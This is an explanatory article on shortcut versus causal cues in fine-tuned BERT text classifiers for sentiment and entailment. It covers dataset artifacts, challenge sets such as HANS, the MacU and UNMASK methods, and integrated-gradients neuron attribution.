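# Locating the neurons that carry shortcut cues in fine-tuned text classifiers, and telling them from neurons that carry causal cues

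## Shortcut cues, causal cues and neurons in a fine-tuned classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It learns from labelled examples and can pick up any cue, meaning any property of the text that helps predict the label. Causal cues are part of what makes the label correct, as the word "dreadful" is in a negative review. Shortcut cues, also called spurious cues, correlate with a label in the training data without making it correct. Some researchers try to find the neurons, the individual units inside the network, through which each kind of cue acts, partly to understand the classifier and partly to remove its shortcuts without retraining it.

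One error shows what such a shortcut can look like. Sun, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning the Spurious Correlations for Improving Generalization of Language Models*, trained a classifier on sentences from film reviews and gave it the fragment "unflinchingly bleak and desperate". The classifier predicted positive, but the correct label is negative. Their explanation is that it had linked "unflinchingly" with praise, and that this link outweighed "bleak" and "desperate". This is a guess based on neuron activity on the fragment, not on deleting the word, but it is plausible because critics tend to use "unflinching" to describe films they admire.

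The other error is systematic. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested a classifier that decides whether one sentence implies another. They gave it pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Neither sentence implies the other, but the classifier predicted "entailment" and scored 0% on these pairs. The two sentences share all their words, and in the training data shared words usually go with entailment.

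### The two tasks and their data

Sentiment analysis determines whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. SST-2 is its standard dataset of short texts. *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language benchmarks, describes it as sentences from film reviews with human sentiment judgements, divided into positive and negative. IMDB consists of whole reviews. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an average of 231 tokens (words or pieces of words) per text in IMDB, against 19 in SST-2. A long review therefore offers many more incidental cues, such as genre, plot and actors' names.

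Natural language inference, also called entailment, is the task of labelling a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely not true, and neutral if it might be true. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced the dataset SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs according to *Lost in Inference* (2024). The premises are image captions, and crowd workers were paid to write a hypothesis for each label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Only five of the genres have training data, so there are two test sets, a "matched" one from those five genres and a "mismatched"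 one from the other five (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017).

The SNLI instructions gave workers one worked example, with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral hypothesis had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction put the pets on a couch. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found similar patterns throughout the finished dataset. Workers wrote entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one ("animal", "outdoors"), neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or a cause, and contradictions by adding a negation. For example, when the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction says that she is not taking money for any of them.

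To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ],

which is high when the two occur together more often than chance would have it. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" stood out for contradiction. So did "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the captions are about dogs. No single word does much of the work, however. None of SNLI's five strongest contradiction words appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. Length is a cue as well: half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral.

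Together these regularities are often enough to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words and adjacent word pairs of the hypothesis, even though the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise. The classifier got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against a baseline of about 35%. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top contradiction features of a hypothesis-only model. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar artifacts in pairs written by language models rather than crowd workers.

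A high hypothesis-only score shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not whether a classifier that sees both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues offered indirect evidence that classifiers do. They split the SNLI test set into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs that it got wrong. The best full model they tried scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, though some of that gap may be because the pairs in the second group are harder.

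### Tests in which the shortcut fails

A cleaner way to detect whether a classifier relies on a shortcut is to build test data in which the shortcut cue points to the wrong label. Researchers call such data a challenge set.

McCoy and colleagues built one for word overlap, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three rules of thumb that a classifier might adopt:

- A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The subject and object swaps above break this rule.
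- A premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but does not imply it.
- A premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the artist slept.

For each rule, HANS has five sentence templates that obey it and five that break it, with 1,000 pairs generated from each template. It uses only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. A prediction of neutral or contradiction counts as "non-entailment".

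Training on MNLI encourages a classifier to adopt the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the rule and 261 that go against it. The 261 are weak counter-evidence because 133 of them have a negation only in the premise (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"). A classifier can get these right with another shortcut, predicting contradiction in all such cases.

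Ravuru and Srivastava recently repeated the test on the standard small BERT model, the usual subject of this research, training it on MNLI three times from different random seeds. It averaged 52.41% on HANS, where guessing gets 50%. The model was right on more than 97% of the pairs where entailment is correct, but on the pairs that break a rule it scored 9.53% for overlap, 1.44% for unbroken stretches and 5.33% for clauses. The overlap score has a standard deviation of 9.78 points across the three runs, so copies of one model with the same training data can differ noticeably in how far they depend on the shortcut. A finding about a neuron in one copy therefore applies only to that copy until it is checked in others.

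The usual challenge sets for sentiment consist of edited reviews. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to rewrite a sample of the 50,000 IMDB reviews so that the opposite label would apply, with no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The parts the worker left unchanged, such as the sport and the genre, now appear with the opposite label. A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews was 80.0% accurate on originals but 51.0% accurate on rewrites. It gave heavy weight to "romantic" as a positive word and "horror" as a negative one. BERT's accuracy fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. On entailment, however, BERT trained on all of SNLI scored 90.4% on original pairs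 and 54.3% on pairs with a rewritten premise.

Contrast sets apply the same idea, with experts making the edits. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, define a contrast set as a few inputs very close to one test example, typically with a different correct label. In one IMDB item, a film that "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience" becomes one that "creates a deep connection". BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the drop was not just because the edited reviews were harder to read. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can show that a classifier has drawn the line between labels in the wrong place, but not that it has drawn the line correctly everywhere.

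HANS has an advantage over the edited reviews for locating neurons because each of its parts isolates a single cue, so a near-zero score on one part shows which cue is at fault. When a classifier fails on an edited review, it may have relied on the genre or missed a subtle edit, such as sarcastic quotation marks.

### BERT and its neurons

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model whose internals most of these studies examine. The model is first pre-trained on a large body of unlabelled text, from which it learns general patterns of language. Researchers then fine-tune it by adding one output layer for the task and continuing training on labelled examples.

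The smaller version, BERT-base, turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention mixes information between positions, so that the vector for "lawyer" can take up something from "called". The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 and compresses them to 768 again. For an incoming vector x,

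z_k = g(w_k · x + b_k) for k = 1, …, 3,072

output = z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + … + z_3072 v_3072 + c

Here w_k is a list of 768 incoming weights, v_k is a list of 768 outgoing weights, and b_k and c are constants. The function g leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. z_k is the activation of neuron k. The incoming weights determine which inputs make z_k large, and the outgoing weights determine what the neuron then adds to the vector. Setting z_k to zero removes the term z_k v_k and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

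The 12 layers contain 36,864 such neurons, and each takes a separate value at every token of the text. "Neuron" can also mean any coordinate of any layer's activation vector. Sun and colleagues map neurons in the feed-forward part. In *Identifying and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Natural Language Understanding*, Sae Lim, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2024) examine neurons throughout the 12 layers but read their values at only one position.

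That position holds CLS, a marker token that BERT places at the start of every input. After the last layer, the classification head (the output layer added for fine-tuning) turns the CLS vector into one score per label, and the scores into probabilities. A neuron's activity at other tokens can affect the prediction only by changing the CLS vector.

Fine-tuning normally adjusts all the weights in the network, not just those in the head, but it starts from the pre-trained weights. A neuron that responds to "not" may well have done so before the model was fine-tuned on entailment pairs, because negation matters for language in general. Fine-tuning may only have connected the neuron to the contradiction label.

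### Which neurons, and what it means to carry a cue

The question is which neurons in a trained classifier carry the shortcut cue, which carry the causal cue, and whether the two groups overlap. Overlap matters in practice because zeroing the shortcut neurons should remove the shortcut with little other harm if the groups are separate, but also damages the classifier's use of real evidence if they are not. Sun and colleagues ask nearly the same question and answer it with a gradient-based score for each neuron. All such answers depend on first deciding which cues count as shortcuts, and researchers do not always agree on that.

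They also depend on which of three claims about a neuron the word "carry" stands for. Let x be a text that contains the cue, and x′ a matching text that lacks it. Let z(x) be the neuron's activation on x, and p(x) the probability of the label that the cue favours.

**The activation correlates with the cue.** Over many such pairs, z(x) differs systematically from z(x′). Recording activations is enough to establish this, but it does not show whether later layers use the difference.

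**The neuron changes the output.** Setting the neuron to another value, often zero, changes p(x). Only an intervention can establish this. The effect may be unrelated to the cue, since a neuron that raises the contradiction score on every input would also meet this condition.

**The cue's influence depends on the neuron.** The cue's influence is the gap p(x) − p(x′). If it depends on the neuron, this gap shrinks when we hold the neuron at z(x′) and leave the cue in the text.

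Suppose a classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.80 when the hypothesis contains "not" and 0.50 when it does not, a gap of 0.30. A researcher leaves "not" in the text but holds one neuron at the value it has without the word. If the probability drops to 0.60, then 0.20 of the gap depended on that neuron. If it stays at 0.80, the cue's effect did not depend on the neuron, however reliably the neuron responds to "not". Now suppose that zeroing a different neuron lowers the two probabilities to 0.70 and 0.40. This neuron affects the output, but removing it does not weaken the shortcut, because the gap is still 0.30.

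Sae Lim and colleagues take the opposite approach. They treat the neuron as a mediator between the cue and the output. They leave the text unchanged and set a single neuron to the value it typically takes when the cue is present. The resulting change in the output is the neuron's indirect effect. A large indirect effect shows that the neuron can transmit the cue's influence by itself, which correlation cannot show. It does not show that the neuron is necessary, because other neurons may carry the same signal. If two neurons are interchangeable, holding either one fixed might change nothing, even though holding both fixed removes the influence entirely. A search that tests neurons one at a time for necessity can therefore miss neurons that are necessary only as a group.

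## Deciding which cues are shortcuts and which are causal

Researchers have to decide which cues count as shortcuts, because nothing inside the network determines this. Suppose a search for shortcut neurons finds one that activates on the word "not" and raises the contradiction score. The neuron is a shortcut neuron, and a candidate for zeroing, if the researcher has classed "not" as a shortcut, but it is a causal-cue neuron and should stay as it is if the researcher has classed "not" as part of what makes a hypothesis contradict its premise. No later measurement can correct a wrong choice, because the neuron's activations and effects are the same either way. Researchers disagree about "not" because they disagree about what makes a correlation spurious.

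### Is every predictive word a shortcut?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, gave the strictest answer: any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word does go with positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also turn up in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and would not decide on the word alone. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label, so that for every word x and label y

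p(y | x) = 1 / (number of labels).

They accept that someone who only wants to sort reviews has good reason to use "amazing", but they question whether a high test score is evidence of understanding language.

Real datasets depart from this ideal because people favour some combinations of word and label over others. Gardner and colleagues model the bias as a writer who thinks of an example and, if it pairs the word with the disfavoured label, throws it away with probability r. With two labels, the word starts out equally common under both. All the examples with the favoured label survive, and a share 1 − r of the others, so

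p(favoured label | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

For r = 0.2 this is 0.56. Collecting more examples in the same way leaves the 0.56 where it is and only makes it easier to detect. For detection they use a standard test of proportions,

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n ),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, one third for SNLI. To take invented numbers, a word with p̂ = 0.36 has a z of about 0.6 if it occurs 100 times and 8 if it occurs 20,000 times. The pointwise mutual information that Gururangan and colleagues used would rank the two words equally.

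By this test, SNLI has many artifacts, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to" (neutral) and "there" and "near" (entailment). Classifiers learn these artifacts. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to an ALBERT model (a compact relative of BERT) trained on SNLI, and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label against the 50 with the lowest. The first group raised the probability of the label more than the second did, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. As they note, a one-word input is very unnatural, so the figures may not apply to whole sentences.

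This definition is too strict to be much use for locating neurons. If every predictive word is a shortcut, then "dreadful" and "unflinchingly" are both shortcuts. Every neuron that passes on the influence of a single word would be a shortcut neuron, and only neurons that respond to combinations of words could carry a causal cue.

### Correlation with the label and effect on the label

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that two words can have the same correlation with a label for different reasons. In a dataset whose reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. But in the sentence "the pizza was amazing", replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses the sentiment, while replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves it unchanged. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza but would be unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult, so the pizza correlation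 is the one likely to fail on new data.

A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose that positive reviews are split evenly between saying the food "was delicious" and saying it "wasn't disappointing", and negative reviews between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Neither "delicious" nor "wasn't" correlates with the label, but changing either one in a given sentence flips the label. A dataset can therefore meet Gardner and colleagues' condition even when the label depends heavily on each word.

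Eisenstein concludes that a shortcut must correlate with the label, but that correlation alone does not make a cue a shortcut. The cues worth removing predict the label even though changing them would not change the correct label. Finding them requires knowledge of the task, because one cannot tell from statistics alone that the sentiment of a review should not depend on which actors are in the film.

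### Necessary but not sufficient

Negation fits neither side of that division well, because changing it often does change the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, account for such cues by distinguishing two meanings of "spurious". In the first, the cue is irrelevant to the label, as a director's name is in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", which is positive with or without "Spielberg". In the second, the cue matters but does not determine the label by itself. For example, the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", but a reader can't tell what the label should be if "not" is blanked out.

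They express the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. For a cue and a label y:

- The **probability of necessity** (PN) is taken over examples that have the cue and the label y. It is the probability that the label would stop being y if the cue were replaced by something else that fits the sentence.
- The **probability of sufficiency** (PS) is taken over examples that have neither the cue nor the label y. It is the probability that adding the cue would make the label y.

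PN and PS both concern the correct label, as a person would judge it, not the classifier's prediction. To illustrate with "not" and contradiction, suppose we replace "not" in the hypotheses of 100 contradictions that contain it. If 80 stop being contradictions, PN is 0.80. Now suppose we insert "not" into the hypotheses of 100 pairs that lack it, 50 entailments and 50 neutral. If 40 of the entailments become contradictions and all the neutral pairs stay neutral, since denying something the premise leaves open is still neutral, PS is 40/100, or 0.40. For a director's name and a positive label, both numbers would be close to zero.

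Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a cue as 1 − PS, which makes it 0.60 for "not" in this example and about 1 for the director's name. They acknowledge that almost any word has some spuriousness by this definition, because context can override nearly anything. They therefore mainly divide low-PS cues into irrelevant ones, which have low PN, and ones that are necessary but not sufficient, which have high PN. The averages hide exceptions in both groups. For example, in the review "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", a film's title does decide the sentiment.

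To estimate PN on real data, they masked the cue, had a language model fill the gap with a different word, and relabelled the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. With only 20 examples, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 means little, but chance is unlikely to explain why both are so far from zero. So negation and word overlap, the two best-known shortcuts in entailment data, are both cues that a perfect reader would need.

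The distinction between irrelevant and necessary cues also affects how researchers test for shortcuts. To check whether a classifier relies on an irrelevant cue, a researcher can change the cue and see whether the prediction changes. Changing a necessary cue should change the prediction, so the researcher has to keep the cue and change its surroundings, as HANS does with word overlap. The new surroundings may cause errors of their own. Joshi and colleagues found that BERT-base correctly classified 12.9% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS, but 82.5% of the non-entailment pairs in MNLI in which over 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. HANS relies on constructions, such as the passive, that are rare in MNLI, so some of BERT's errors on it may come from unfamiliar constructions rather than reliance on overlap.

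This distinction also matters for editing. When Joshi and colleagues erased information about word overlap, a necessary cue, from the representation of RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, its accuracy on the task fell sharply. Accuracy fell only slightly when they erased an irrelevant cue, a "!!" they had planted in the data. Zeroing all the neurons that respond to a necessary cue risks the same sharp drop.

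### MacU's word lists

Sun and colleagues use word lists to decide which cues are shortcuts and which are causal. Each label has a causal list and a shortcut list. Their method, MacU, scores a neuron by how strongly it affects the match between the words the classifier attends to and the words on a list.

To make the causal lists they gave ChatGPT the training texts and asked it to "extract tokens that are causally correlated to the different labels". Two annotators then independently marked words that did not fit a human understanding of cause. Words that both had marked came off the list, and a third annotator decided the disputed ones. The lists hold about 8,000 words for sentiment and nearly 7,000 for entailment. These are some of the published examples:

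| Label | Words listed as causal |
|---|---|
| Positive | yes, happy, charm, award, beautiful |
| Negative | abnormal, abolish, fail, absurdly, paradoxical |
| Entailment | necessity, consistency, indispensable, sufficient |
| Contradiction | no, not, inconsistency, dispute |
| Neutral | balance, objectivity, impartiality, neutrality |

The shortcut lists follow from the causal ones by a rule:

shortcut words for label j = causal words for all the other labels + irrelevant words.

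The irrelevant words are common ones such as "where", "a", "is", "he" and "woman". "Fail" is causal for the negative class and a shortcut for the positive class. Sun and colleagues considered treating every non-causal word as a shortcut, but feared that removing so many words would damage the classifier. They also preferred human judgement to automatic extraction because a model used to identify its own causal words may reproduce its own biases.

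The rule puts "fail" on the shortcut list for "positive", even though the word is not associated with positive reviews. A classifier that attends to "fail" and predicts positive has either misread the sentence or correctly read something like "does not fail", and in neither case has it followed a coincidence in the data. The rule also has no obvious place for words whose link to the label really is coincidental. "Unflinchingly", which Sun and colleagues blame for a wrong positive prediction, gets onto the list for "positive" only if someone took it for a cause of negative reviews or for an irrelevant word. The same is true of genres and directors' names. The irrelevant words do include a few real artifacts, though probably by accident. For example, Gururangan and colleagues found that crowd workers tend to remove gender when they write entailments, so "woman" and "girl" carry some information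 about the label in SNLI.

Most of the entailment examples describe relations between statements and look like synonyms of the label names. SNLI hypotheses, however, are about people and animals in photographs, and the words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of SNLI entailments are "outdoors", "least", "instrument", "outside" and "animal". If the rest of the list resembles the published part, few of its words can occur in the data often enough to affect a neuron's score. "No" and "not" are exceptions, so negation may account for much of what MacU measures for contradiction.

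It therefore matters whether "not" belongs on the causal list. Gururangan and colleagues treat negation as an artifact of how crowd workers write contradictions. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) supports this view, noting that the correlation between negation and contradiction is absent from text written under more natural conditions. But Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, say that one could call "not" a genuine feature of contradiction, and Joshi and colleagues' estimate of its necessity is consistent with this. Eisenstein adds that singling out negation needs a further argument, because changing "wasn't" affects the label in the same way as changing "delicious".

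Both sides are right about different pairs, because whether "not" is causal depends on the pair. In "The differential will not grow", the negation creates the contradiction. If the classifier predicts contradiction for a neutral pair that contains "not", it is using the shortcut. A list of words can't distinguish these cases. MacU also picks the list by the classifier's predicted label, even when that label is wrong. When "not" misleads the classifier into predicting contradiction, MacU counts its attention to "not" as use of causal evidence. When the classifier correctly predicts entailment for a hypothesis containing "not", MacU counts the same attention as use of a shortcut. A neuron that detects negation can therefore score on both lists, so some of the overlap between the two groups of neurons may come from the lists rather than the network.

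Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their lists also miss combinations of words, since they cover "fail" but not "not fail". Schwartz and Stanovsky give a four-line training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but a classifier can still take a shortcut by memorising the pairs. If it has learned that "very good" means positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Listing pairs would still miss shortcuts that depend on three words, and Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that a dataset balanced for every combination would have nothing left to learn.

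### Testing which cues a classifier depends on

Ravuru and Srivastava start from the classifier's behaviour instead. Their pipeline, UNMASK, which they applied to MNLI, looks for patterns that correlate with a label and then tests whether a trained classifier depends on them.

1. **Proposing patterns.** OpenAI's GPT-4o read 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and suggested surface patterns. It wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, for example whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. This gave 625 candidates, and 172 remained after checks of the code and the removal of duplicates.
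2. **Filtering by statistics.** A pattern had to be significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. Ravuru and Srivastava then grouped patterns that tend to occur together and kept the ten with the best scores.
3. **Screening.** For each of the ten, they checked whether the classifier over-predicts the associated label on pairs that have the pattern but a different correct label. All ten passed.
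4. **Editing.** GPT-4o rewrote pairs so that the pattern disappeared and the correct label stayed the same. The code confirmed the first condition. For the second, another language model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the new pair without seeing the old label. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as exploited if the edits lower the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

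Nine of the ten patterns passed the last step on BERT, and six passed on RoBERTa-base. For each model, the same patterns passed in all three training runs. Five of the ten are below. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds of the label when the pattern is absent.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Mean change after edit (points) | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
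| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

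The strength of a correlation in the data is evidently a poor guide to how much a classifier uses it. Because the models differ, a list of shortcuts made for one classifier may also be wrong for another, even when both learned from the same data.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation. Its average change is close to that of the negation pattern, but Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect that size. They still lean towards thinking the models do not use this pattern, but the data fit a real effect about as well.

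In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava treat negation as a shortcut, while Joshi and colleagues call it necessary. The results do not conflict, because the two groups made different edits. Joshi and colleagues replaced the negation with a word of another meaning and asked whether the correct label changed. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the meaning, changed the wording and asked whether the prediction changed. For example, they edited a hypothesis that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" in Nepal may be pagodas, because "no one knows" how to build in that style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot use" the form because the style "is unknown". "Cannot" is still a negation, but the code does not look for it. A drop in the contradiction score after such an edit shows that the classifier relies on particular negation words, but not that it should ignore negation.

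The edits can also change the meaning of the text. In a hand check of 50 accepted MNLI edits, five had weakened the original, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". In those cases a lower contradiction score may be the right response. If one edit in ten lowered the probability by a hypothetical 50 points because of such weakening, it would account for 5 points of the average change, a large part of the 7.9 measured for negation. Weakening cannot explain all of the change, however, because on three of the contradiction patterns the same edits changed BERT's scores and left RoBERTa's almost unaffected, and a real change of meaning should have affected both. One edit also often removes several patterns at once, so each figure is an upper limit on what its pattern contributes.

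### The sentiment result

UNMASK selected ten patterns with strong correlations for each of two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. Only five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT exploited none of them. The average change was 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because the patterns were lists of words that express the sentiment the label records, such as "stupid", "crap", "sucks" and "terrible" for negative reviews.

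The result shows that BERT does not depend on these particular words when the text contains equivalent evidence, not that it ignores them. An edit that removes "terrible" and keeps the review negative has to leave or add some other sign of a negative opinion. For example, "The acting is terrible" might become "The acting ruins every scene". A classifier that relies entirely on sentiment vocabulary could pass this test by using "ruins", and a long IMDB review probably contains a dozen other such words.

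*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the prediction stays the same, while a sensitivity test makes the smallest change that reverses the correct label and checks that the prediction changes too. UNMASK's edits are invariance tests. Showing that BERT uses "terrible" as a causal cue would take a sensitivity test, such as changing the word to "superb". The reviews that crowd workers rewrote for Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton are sensitivity tests.

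BERT may still use shortcuts for sentiment despite this result. The experiment tested only sentiment words, so it left out more likely shortcuts such as "horror" and "romantic", which misled the linear classifier of Kaushik and colleagues. UNMASK cannot test subtler cues of topic or style, because nobody can write them as a simple true-or-false check on the text. The experiment also used one training run of one model, whereas the MNLI verdicts are based on three runs of each of two models.

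UNMASK therefore gives a neuron search better-supported shortcut cues than a word list does, at least for entailment, but it supplies no causal cues for comparison. Causal cues have to come from edits that change the correct label, and a person still has to decide the new label.

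## Scoring neurons with integrated gradients

An attribution score measures how much one neuron contributed to a chosen output, such as the probability of "contradiction". One possible score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the neuron's activation changes. One backward pass through the network computes it for every neuron. But the gradient only describes tiny changes around the current activation, and a neuron can matter a great deal even when such changes have almost no effect. Integrated gradients addresses this by adding up gradients over a range of activations. In MacU, Sun and colleagues use a version that differs from the original in ways that affect what it measures.

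### From a gradient to an integral

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method to score a network's inputs, such as words or pixels. They show the weakness of a plain gradient with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0),

which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would vanish if x were zero. The output is saturated: x has already had its full effect, so a little more or less of it changes nothing.

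The remedy is to start from a baseline, usually zero, and follow the output all the way up. For a single neuron, let P(z) be the probability of a label when we set the neuron to z and leave everything else alone. Let z̄ be the neuron's actual activation and P′ the gradient of P. The neuron moves along the path αz̄ as α goes from 0 to 1, and its score is

score = z̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αz̄) dα.

The factor z̄ is there because the neuron rises by z̄ dα when α rises by dα, so the output rises by P′(αz̄) z̄ dα. Adding up all these small rises gives the total rise:

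score = P(z̄) − P(0).

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m equal steps:

score ≈ (z̄ / m) · [ P′(z̄/m) + P′(2z̄/m) + … + P′(z̄) ].

For example, suppose the probability of "contradiction" depends on one neuron's activation z as P(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 2z)), and z = 4 for some sentence pair.

| Neuron's value z | Probability P(z) | Gradient P′(z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.210 |
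| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.035 |
| 4 (actual) | 0.998 | 0.005 |

At the neuron's actual activation, the gradient is 0.005, and multiplying the two gives only 0.02, but zeroing the neuron would lower the probability by 0.88. A sum with four steps gives 0.500 + 0.210 + 0.035 + 0.005 = 0.75, and one with 20 steps gives 0.86. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the exact value.

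When only one neuron's activation varies, integrated gradients computes the effect of zeroing that neuron, which one extra run of the classifier can measure directly. The method is more useful when it scales all the neurons in a layer up from zero together, because each backward pass then gives gradients for every neuron in the layer. Each neuron's score is its activation times its average gradient along this shared path. The scores add up to the difference between the output with the layer intact and the output with the whole layer set to zero, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

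The two versions can disagree, most clearly about neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose the output is z₁ + z₂ but can't exceed 1, and both neurons have an activation of 1. Zeroing either one leaves the output at 1, so each scores zero when varied alone. If they rise together from zero, the output grows until both reach 0.5 and then stays at 1, so each neuron scores 0.5. Raising a layer's neurons together can therefore reveal interchangeable neurons that zeroing one neuron at a time would miss, at least if they are in the same layer.

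Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a straight path by proving that, among methods that add up gradients along a path, only the straight-path method always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still depends on assumptions.

The choice of baseline is another assumption, and it probably matters more for locating cues. If a neuron's activation is 1.0 on hypotheses without "not" and 1.2 on hypotheses with it, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero credits the neuron with the effect of the whole 1.2, although the cue accounts for only 0.2. A high score therefore shows that the neuron changes the output, but not that the cue's influence depends on it.

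### Knowledge neurons and their descendants

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method from inputs to hidden neurons with a quantity they call conductance. They raise the input from its baseline, let each neuron move as it normally would, and count the part of the output change that passes through it. If F is the output, the conductance of a neuron with activation z is

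∫₀¹ (∂F/∂z) · (dz/dα) dα.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this is the same as computing integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along the path the neurons' activations follow as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. The hidden-layer form is also easier to compute.

Dhamdhere and colleagues examined a sentiment classifier of an older type than BERT, among other networks. Three of its units had high conductance for the phrase "not good". The same units were prominent in other sentences with negations, such as one about results that "if not memorable, are at least interesting". On 100 review sentences, conductance had an average correlation of 0.88 with the effect of removing a unit, compared with 0.19 for the unit's activation. The plain gradient times the activation had a higher correlation,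 0.99. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider that figure inflated, because removing units one at a time is much like taking a gradient. Still, it suggests that saturation of single units was rare in this network.

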